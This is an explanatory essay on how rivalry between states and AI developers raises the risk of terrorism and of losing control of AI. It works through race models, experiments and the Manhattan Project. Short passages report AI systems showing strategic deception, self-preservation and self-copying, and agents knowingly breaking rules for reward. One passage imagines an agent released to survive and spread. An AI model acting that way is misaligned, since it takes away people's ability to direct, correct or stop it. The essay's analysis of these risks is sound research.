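# How strategic competition drives terrorism and risky decisions in AI development

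## What it means for competition to drive a risk

Strategic competition is rivalry in which each side judges its position by comparing it with the other's. Two neighbouring petrol stations compete this way when one cuts its price only because the other did. States compete over armies, territory and technology, and companies compete over customers, staff and investment. Most of this competition does little harm, and some of it does good. It becomes dangerous when fear of losing leads a government, company or person to take a risk they would otherwise refuse.

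Writers on security trace two dangers to that fear. The first is deliberate harm, above all terrorism. A state may arm militants against its neighbour, or build weapons that later reach people it never meant to equip. The second is the decision to build or release advanced artificial intelligence (AI) despite a known chance of losing control of it. It is hard to check whether rivalry is to blame, because competitors usually have other reasons for what they do as well.

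### The main terms

Race dynamics are the pressure to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might arrive first. Suppose two newspapers have the same scoop. The editor who calls one more source may print second, so neither editor makes the call, and eventually one of the papers prints something false. Both papers would do better if both editors made the call. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. An editor who wrongly believes the other paper has the story feels the same pressure.

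Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm, by a state, a group or an individual. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write a convincing letter from a bank is misusing it, even though nothing in the software has failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that following instructions correctly cannot prevent harm when the instruction itself is harmful. Terrorism is violence or the threat of it against civilians for a political or ideological end, such as bombing a market to force a government out of a province. The bank fraud is therefore misuse but not terrorism. Terrorists are mainly non-state groups and individuals, some with state backing.

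Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen suddenly, as when a car's accelerator sticks, or gradually, as when a firm relies on payroll software for so long that no employee could pay the staff without it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which control is lost only if regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

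When someone estimates the probability of loss of control, it matters which kind they mean. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events into three grades: deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. A 10% chance of strict loss of control would be far more serious than a 10% chance of a deviation, which might be an ordinary engineering problem.

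### Three threats and how rivalry links them

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a matter of national security. It links three threats in a single argument: rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

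States have no authority above them, so each guards its strength relative to the others. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might locate its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that cancelled their nuclear deterrent. That prospect tempts states to race, and it tempts those that are behind to attack or sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds. The three authors think the threat of such attacks could serve as a deterrent.

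The same systems could give terrorists and other small groups abilities that only states have had. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000 despite its limited expertise. They argue that a similar group could do far worse with AI to guide it through designing a pathogen, and that defenders would struggle because cures take time and the software in power and water systems can go unrepaired for years. Rivalry between states can add to this risk. Some opponents of regulation don't want to require testing of AI models for weapons-related abilities because they say it would let China win. A government that accepted this argument would leave terrorists better equipped in order to compete with another state. Because AI-assisted attacks may be hard to trace, an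 attack could also set great powers against each other.

For the third threat, Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes by which people might lose control:

- Gradual dependence. Companies and armies hand decisions to AI because those who refuse fall behind. Each step saves time or money, and after enough steps nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the services that depend on them.
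- Deliberate release. One person sets loose a capable AI agent without safeguards, perhaps with instructions to survive and spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes human decisions to release highly agentic systems among the possible causes.
- Runaway automated research. AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. The authors imagine one AI researcher working at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even a tenfold overall speed-up would squeeze a decade of progress into a year, too fast for people to test and correct each generation.

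Competition contributes directly to gradual dependence, because it puts anyone who keeps a human in charge at a disadvantage, and to runaway research, because whoever starts first could gain a lasting lead. Its connection with deliberate release is less direct. The person who releases the agent may not care about any rival, but may have obtained it because developers in a hurry published it or guarded it badly.

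Hendrycks and his co-authors also argue that competition could raise risk tolerance, the highest probability of disaster that a decision-maker will accept for a given prize. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war. Similar reasoning, they write, could push officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton named before the first atomic test.

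Simple arithmetic shows how a sane official could accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Suppose the official values a safe victory for their own side at 100, a safe victory for the rival at 70 and a loss of control at 0, and that racing guarantees arriving first. Racing at a risk *p* is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*), while standing aside is worth 70, so the official will race at any risk below 30%. If they expect the rival to lose control one time in five, standing aside is worth only 56, and the limit rises to 44%. Without a rival, the official could wait until the system is safe, and if the delay reduced the value of success by one point, the limit would fall to 1%. The numbers are invented, and formal race models treat the problem with more care, but the example shows that a moderate dislike of the rival's victory and a belief that racing works are enough to produce a double-digit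 tolerance. The overall risk also grows with the number of competitors. If two powers each run an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 19%.

Still, the claim is a forecast. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that officials "could" accept such odds, but they don't name any who have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats the claim and adds detail on how racing would raise the risk itself. Racing would leave less time for research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, draw money away from that research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation between the United States and China harder. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may end up deciding for everyone. These details make the forecast more plausible, but the paper gives no case in which it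 came true.

The evidence for loss of control is uneven. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Rendall and his co-authors argue that newer systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations from August 2026 into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to determine whether and how today's abilities would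 lead to loss of control as they grow. Uuk and colleagues did not review gradual dependence on AI, the route to loss of control where competitive pressure plays the clearest role.

### Motive and means

The phrase "competition drives risk" covers two causal claims that need different evidence. Competition may give competitors a motive, as when a government backs an attack to weaken its neighbour or a company releases a model early because another company is about to. It may also give outsiders the means to cause harm, through weapons, AI models or weak security. For example, if two pharmacies compete for customers until both stop checking prescriptions, someone who already wants to poison a relative can do so more easily.

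Showing that competition motivated a decision requires evidence of what the decision-maker believed about the rival and whether that belief changed the decision. Showing that competition gave an attacker the means requires evidence that the attacker obtained something the competitors produced and that it made a difference. The attacker's beliefs about the competition are not needed, since the attacker may never have heard of it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on evidence of that difference for AI. They hold that a claim that a model made a user more dangerous requires a comparison with what the same sort of user could do without it. If a terrorist downloads a model and learns only what a library would have taught, the race that produced the model has not made the terrorist more capable.

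The remedies also differ. Easing a rivalry weakens the motive but leaves the weapons already in circulation. Locks, export controls and screening can keep dangerous things from terrorists even while the rivalry continues. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope states will cooperate on such measures because, they argue, all states have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. State sponsorship of an armed group combines both mechanisms, since the state acts from rivalry and the group, which has its own aims, receives the arms.

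### How much weight experts give to competition

Competition seldom causes a disaster by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that it often acts indirectly, by shortening testing, widening access, thinning safety margins, bringing release forward or making competitors less willing to coordinate. They add that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability, agreements between competitors and the commercial value of reliable products can counteract these pressures. An airline, for example, would lose passengers after a crash. Their analysis is conceptual, and they conclude that the effect of competition has to be established separately in each setting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory game in which players who had fallen behind made more unsafe choices. This suggests that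 the effect may depend on circumstances, but the finding came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed.

Figures for the size of the danger come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

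Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if governments and companies carried on as before, and at 7% with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, one of the largest drops for any risk. One expert thought that developers could quite easily reduce the competition between them, for instance by founding a jointly owned insurance company and policing each other through it, but was less sure about rivalry between states. Another expected firms to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable, as car and chemical makers had done with their products.

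These numbers are weaker evidence for the causal claim than they appear. The description the experts rated already included the claim, defining competitive dynamics as a race "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so they were estimating the severity of an effect they had been told exists. Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in the subject, and when the whole panel chose its top three concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk are not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers. The 16.6% also cannot be used as an estimate of the double-digit gamble that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than permanent loss of control.

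### Four questions for each case

A survey cannot establish why a particular government or company acted as it did. That requires examining decisions one at a time and asking the same four questions about each.

1. What risk did the decision-makers know about? The answer depends on what they had been told or had worked out by then. Nobody can knowingly accept a danger that they have not noticed, however obvious it looks afterwards.

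2. Who was the rival? "The competition" is too vague. The rival should have a name, and it matters whether the threat was real, since a mistaken fear can move people as strongly as a sound one. Rendall and colleagues, for example, doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence, whatever Americans believe.

3. Would the choice have been different without the rival? The best evidence comes from a rival that drops out halfway. If the work then carries on at the same speed, rivalry was not what kept it going. Private records from the time deserve more trust than public statements, because "our competitors leave us no choice" is a convenient thing for a company to tell a regulator.

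4. Does something else explain the choice as well? Profit is the hardest alternative to separate from rivalry. A company that would have launched the same product on the same day as a monopolist was following the money; one that hurried because a later launch would have earned less was responding to a competitor. Ideology can be enough for an attacker, or for somebody who believes that machines ought to replace humanity. Scientists sometimes go ahead because they want to know whether a thing works. And a dangerous sample may leave a laboratory because nobody was in charge of the freezer.

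## A race between developers, in theory and in the laboratory

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a short mathematical model to examine how a developer that would take no risks on its own behaves once it has a competitor. Many later studies of AI races build on this model.

### The basic model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which covers its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

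A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

In the model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety, because it would lose nothing by finishing late. All the danger therefore comes from competition. Because this is an assumption, the model cannot show that competition is the main source of danger in real AI development, but it can be used to work out how the danger changes with the size of a lead, the number of teams and what they know about each other.

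Suppose a team is sure to win if it accepts a risk *r* of disaster, and that otherwise a rival will win safely. Racing is worth 1 − *r* and standing aside is worth 1 − *e*, so the team races whenever *r* is smaller than *e*. Its enmity, *e*, is therefore also the limit on the risk it will accept. The imagined official who valued a rival's safe victory at 70 out of 100 had an enmity of 0.3, which gave a limit of 30%. That limit rose once the official expected the rival to be careless, so a team can become more reckless because it doubts a rival's competence as well as because it dislikes the rival.

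### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Now suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable both are. The leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ, and the leader has chosen a safety of *s*. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the whole lead by dropping precautions, so its own safety must fall below *s* − Δ. A victory on those terms is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. The laggard therefore stays behind when

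*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford while staying ahead. It chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth no more to it than the 0.2 it gets when the leader wins. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety doubles to 0.8 and the risk drops to 20%. If instead the lead shrinks to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, the risk rises to 80%.

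*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also shows that the laggard in this case chooses a safety level equal to the leader's multiplied by 1 − *e*. In the first example, the laggard's safety level is 0.2, which means it accepts an 80% risk. The laggard loses the race, but its willingness to take that risk stops the leader from slowing down.

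Both teams would do better if the leader took every precaution and the laggard let it win. The leader could then expect a payoff of 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.2. They can't reach that outcome separately, because once the leader slowed to total safety, the laggard could gain by overtaking it with a safety level just under 0.8. To escape this collective action problem, the teams would need a promise they could trust.

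The formula has one implausible consequence. When two teams are equally capable, Δ is zero, so safety is also zero and disaster is certain, no matter how mild their enmity is. This happens because the model assumes that even the slightest advantage guarantees a win, an assumption that later models drop.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know no team's capability, not even their own, races in which they know only their own, and races in which they know everyone's. In each case they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

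Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row, the risk is higher with five teams and lower with less enmity. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At enmity 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

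Ignorance is the safest state because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has little reason to think that cutting corners will decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but it can win only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm. They add that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

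Teams can lower enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging, and a merger also reduces the number of competitors. Secrecy is a riskier remedy because it can undermine the trust that such agreements need.

### When luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker performer win sometimes. They add a decisiveness parameter, *m*, that sets how strongly a small advantage affects the result. A state that outperforms another by 0.1 has a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and 99% when *m* is 50. The original model is the limit as *m* goes to infinity.

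Suppose two equally capable states, which know they are equal, have both chosen safety *s*, and one trims its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/(*m* × *e*), and if this value is above 1, both states choose total safety. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 20% when *m* is 5, 60% when it is 10 and 80% when it is 20. At an enmity of 0.1 and an *m* of 10 there is no risk, so luck removes the odd result in which near-friends destroy each other.

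Luck also changes how information about rivals affects safety. Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer by revealing a wide gap, or more dangerous by revealing a narrow one. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. Unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could therefore make a race more dangerous.

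Emery-Xu and his colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities with the long-range missiles of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows that a country can build up its arsenal because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead, but it doesn't test the model, since they chose it as an illustration.

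### If the loser also matters, or safety is partly free

The basic model has a single winner, and only the winner's AI can fail. In reality, projects that eventually lose also run dangerous tests. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors let the loser's precautions affect the final risk, the race becomes more dangerous. Each state gets less of the benefit from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions, and the likely loser tends to be less careful than the likely winner. If the race is also highly decisive, the risk can come close to its maximum even when enmity is low.

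Other departures from the single-winner assumption reduce the danger. States that build a new fighter jet or tank seldom risk everything to finish first, because coming second leaves them only slightly worse off. AI companies that expect to share a market also have less reason to take such risks, since second place can still be profitable. But a developer that expects the winner to take nearly everything will behave as if its enmity were high, even if it bears its rivals no ill will. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this situation with ordinary theories of investment, in which an investor who waits keeps a valuable option and one who fails loses only the money spent. In a winner-takes-all race to AI that matches human abilities, waiting loses much of its value, and a failure harms everybody.

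Safety work doesn't always slow a developer down, either. A developer that tests its code may find errors that would have delayed it, and a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Suppose only precautions beyond 0.5 on the safety scale slow a team down. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the laggard would gain no speed by dropping below 0.5. The leader could choose 0.7 and stay ahead, and the risk would fall from 60% to 30%. The race would still erode the precautions that do slow a team down, such as waiting for outside testers or leaving a finished model unreleased. Whether competition is dangerous in practice depends heavily on how much of the necessary safety work slows developers down.

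### Laggards who gamble

A team that is behind cuts corners only in some circumstances. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model rival states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind deploys early if hostility is high and it is capable enough to have a real chance of winning, and otherwise it waits.

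An invented example shows why enmity and the chance of winning both matter. Suppose a win is worth 1 to the laggard, a disaster 0, and a safe win by the leader 1 minus the enmity. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and the leader wins safely the other 50% of the time. If it waits, the leader wins safely. At an enmity of 0.5, deploying is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 and waiting is worth 0.5, so the laggard deploys. At an enmity of 0.3, deploying is worth 0.65 and waiting 0.7, so it waits. It also waits at an enmity of 0.5 if its chance of winning is only 10% and the risk of disaster is still 20%, because deploying is then worth 0.45.

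This reverses part of the earlier result. In Armstrong's model, a narrow lead is always more dangerous than a wide one. Here, the shared risk can fall when a hostile, capable laggard catches up, because it can then compete using technology it understands. Whether it is safer to help the laggard or keep it behind depends on how capable and hostile it is, and outsiders may misjudge both.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state would deploy its most powerful system at any risk below 20%. That system's risk is 25%, so the state uses a weaker one with a 5% risk. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15%. The state switches to it, and the danger triples from 5% to 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. It occurs when rivals were holding back their riskiest technology. If they were going to use it anyway, the same research makes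 everybody safer.

### Where regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of virtual companies that imitate the strategies of more successful ones instead of calculating the best strategy for themselves. Each company can always develop safely, never do so, or start safely and then copy its opponent's last move. Cutting corners speeds development but may cause a setback that wipes out the company's earnings.

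When companies can win the race quickly and corner-cutting makes them 1.5 times as fast, the results fall into three zones:

- If the probability of a setback is below 33%, everyone cuts corners and earns more on average by doing so. Regulation would reduce welfare.
- Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better by developing safely, but corner-cutters still win. Regulation helps.
- Above 78%, the danger deters companies without any regulation.

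Two companies that both cut corners earn at 1.5 times the normal rate, so they come out ahead unless setbacks take more than a third of their earnings. A single company has a stronger incentive, because cutting corners also lets it take the whole prize from a cautious rival. Against an even mix of cautious and corner-cutting opponents, it earns 4.5 times as much as a safe company before setbacks, and only a setback risk above 78% would cancel that advantage.

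The zone below 33% is a poor guide to the risk of losing control of AI, because Han and his colleagues measure welfare by the average earnings of the companies in the race. They report that the boundaries still hold when a setback also harms the other competitors, but the calculation still leaves out people outside the race. Although a 30% chance that a company loses its investment might be worth taking for faster progress, few members of the public would accept a 30% chance that people lose control of AI for good.

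### Racing because the other side might

In the models above, each competitor can reduce safety a little at a time, and someone always gains by cutting slightly more. The incentives look different if racing means accepting a large risk all at once. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares racing with a moratorium and sets the safety of a country that races at 0.85, meaning a 15% risk of disaster.

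Suppose two equally capable countries have an enmity of 0.2, and the winner's safety decides the outcome. If both hold back, each wins half the time, and the result is worth 0.9 to each. A country that broke the moratorium and was certain to win would get only 0.85, so it has no reason to break it. But if the other country races and is sure to win, holding back is worth 0.68, while joining in gives an even contest worth about 0.77. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Once enmity rises above 0.3, a sure victory is worth more than a joint moratorium, so a country certain of winning would race even if it trusted the other to hold back.

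*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Inspections can solve a trust dilemma by giving each side the assurance it needs. The same reasoning underlies a company's pledge to hold back unless a rival races ahead.

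In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model a race between two firms and find that a low risk of disaster can sustain endless racing, while a high risk rules it out. They also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to pace themselves, which is in tension with older advice that ignorance is safest. Companies that never intend to cooperate may race less if they can't see each other's capabilities, but those that want to slow down together need to see whether the others have slowed down too.

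### Dangerous releases without a race

A reckless release can happen without rivalry. Suppose five laboratories have each built a similar AI model that is too dangerous to publish, and all five care only about the public good. Each tests the model separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a majority of the five had to agree first, the chance would fall below 1%.

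The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose optimism is mistaken. The 41% figure holds only if the laboratories make their errors independently. If they all relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together, and the figure would be 10%.

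The curse and the race can lead to the same outcome, so they have to be distinguished by what the developer believes. A laboratory under the curse thinks its model is safe, while one in a race knows about the danger and accepts it because of a rival. Reducing enmity would not help the five public-spirited laboratories, but pooling their test results would help a great deal. Competition can still make the curse worse, since rivals are less willing to share those results.

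### The race game with real players

People may behave differently from what models predict, because those predictions depend on the models' assumptions. Fernández Domingos and Han had online volunteers play a racing game in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. They analysed data from 338 participants.

In every round both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more points that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. Its probability was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending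 on the group. The loser faced no setback and kept the points from the individual rounds.

In a nine-round game in the 90% group, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Each is tempted to switch to Unsafe for a single round, because a player who does so alone wins the whole prize at a 10% risk and can expect about 99 points. If both play Unsafe throughout, each can expect about 7. In the 10% group, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both had always chosen Safe. Unsafe play was a sensible choice for the pair in that group, so its frequency there is weak evidence of recklessness.

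Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gambles did not predict how often they chose it.

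The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour differed from what their original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a difference that just reached statistical significance. But this group played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

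The more striking results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the planned ones had failed. These results need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because someone who looks for many patterns will find some by chance.

Players responded most clearly to their opponent's last move. In the fullest versions of the main analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe and the race was close to level, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. The effect was statistically significant whether or not the analysis included the player's first move of the game (*p* = 0.002 and *p* = 0.001).

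The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safely, the player further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe. This effect was significant when the analysis included the first move (*p* = 0.048) but not when it didn't (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the type of analysis that the researchers had originally registered, neither the opponent's last move (*p* = 0.057) nor race position (*p* = 0.064) was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper's title, which states that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, is stronger than these results justify. The idea is still reasonable, since earlier tournament experiments reviewed in the paper found that people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning.

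The game's design limits what it can show about AI. Every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group of people playing alone. Without one, the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition on Unsafe play from the effect of the higher pay in each round.

The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it. If a leading developer lost control of its AI, a careful developer that had fallen behind would suffer too. That gives the careful developer less reason to stay behind, so the game may understate the pressure to race. But people might be more careful when strangers' lives are at stake than when they are risking £2 of their own money.

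The theory didn't closely match how people played either. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game, similar to the one in *To regulate or not*. At its standard settings, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three groups, but the actual rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. Its predictions came closer only when the researchers made imitation much less sensitive to payoffs and let virtual players change strategy at random more often. People evidently responded to the incentives, but much more weakly and erratically than the virtual players did at the standard settings.

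### AI players and role-playing games

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 83%, compared with 56% for the human players. Behaviour varied much less within each model than among the people. When three to five copies of GPT-5-nano raced, those behind took more risks, as the human study suggested. But when the researchers instructed the model to play a character who liked risk, the leaders took more risks than those behind.

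The team also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore produce believable moves without tracking the state of the race. These results are a poor substitute for human evidence, but they matter for anyone who plans to let AI agents make competitive decisions.

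Role-playing exercises come closer to real politics. In Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and companies developing advanced AI, and they can bargain, spy and face sudden crises, none of which the laboratory game includes. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published lessons from 43 of these games in 2025, based on the facilitators' observations. They report that races destabilised the simulated world and that players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. However, the organisers wrote the scenarios with AI races in mind and did not run matched games without a rival, so readers cannot separate the effect of competition from that of the script.

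## American nuclear weapons decisions, 1942 to 1950

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, offers a rough version of the comparison that the race games lacked, because Germany, the rival its scientists feared, was out of the race before they finished. In 1949, many of the same people advised on whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. By then the Soviet Union was the new rival and had just tested its own atomic bomb.

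### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Early in 1942 the physicists Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed using one to start fusion, in which light atoms join together and release energy. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Teller's first equations relied on very rough approximations and suggested that such a bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. By the time J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, hosted a conference in Berkeley that summer, more realistic calculations indicated that a fusion bomb would not have this effect.

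The same question arose about air. Very hot nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but hot air also loses energy as radiation, so a fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists set out the calculation. They found that the loss was greater at every temperature. Even a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration, would not start a chain reaction in air. They wrote the report a year after the first atomic test, the Trinity explosion of July 1945, so it can't show how confident each physicist was before the test.

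### Compton's three in a million

The limit of three in a million that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite goes back to a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, published 14 years after Trinity. Its author, the novelist Pearl Buck, had interviewed Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Later writers disagree about what she reported. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, says Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the science journalist John Horgan gives a figure of slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that limit. He presents it as the odds Compton had calculated before approving the test, not as a limit chosen in advance. In another version of the story, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*,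 Horgan writes that Compton "allegedly" told Buck this.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Horgan that he had been completely certain the test would not ignite the atmosphere. He worried only that the initiator, which he had helped design, might fail. Compton may still have set a limit, since he may have wanted more reassurance than Bethe did. The physics gives a stronger reason to doubt that he did, because comparing energy gained with energy lost gives a yes or a no rather than a probability. To get odds of three in a million, somebody would have had to guess how likely the calculation was to be wrong. Buck's article is weak evidence that any numerical limit governed the decision in 1945, though it is reasonable evidence of what Compton said in 1959.

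Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, the reverse of "Better dead than Red". Under the break-even rule of the race models, a limit as low as three in a million implies that Compton saw little difference between a Nazi victory and an Allied one compared with the end of the world. If his recollection was honest, fear of Germany did not make him more willing to take this particular risk.

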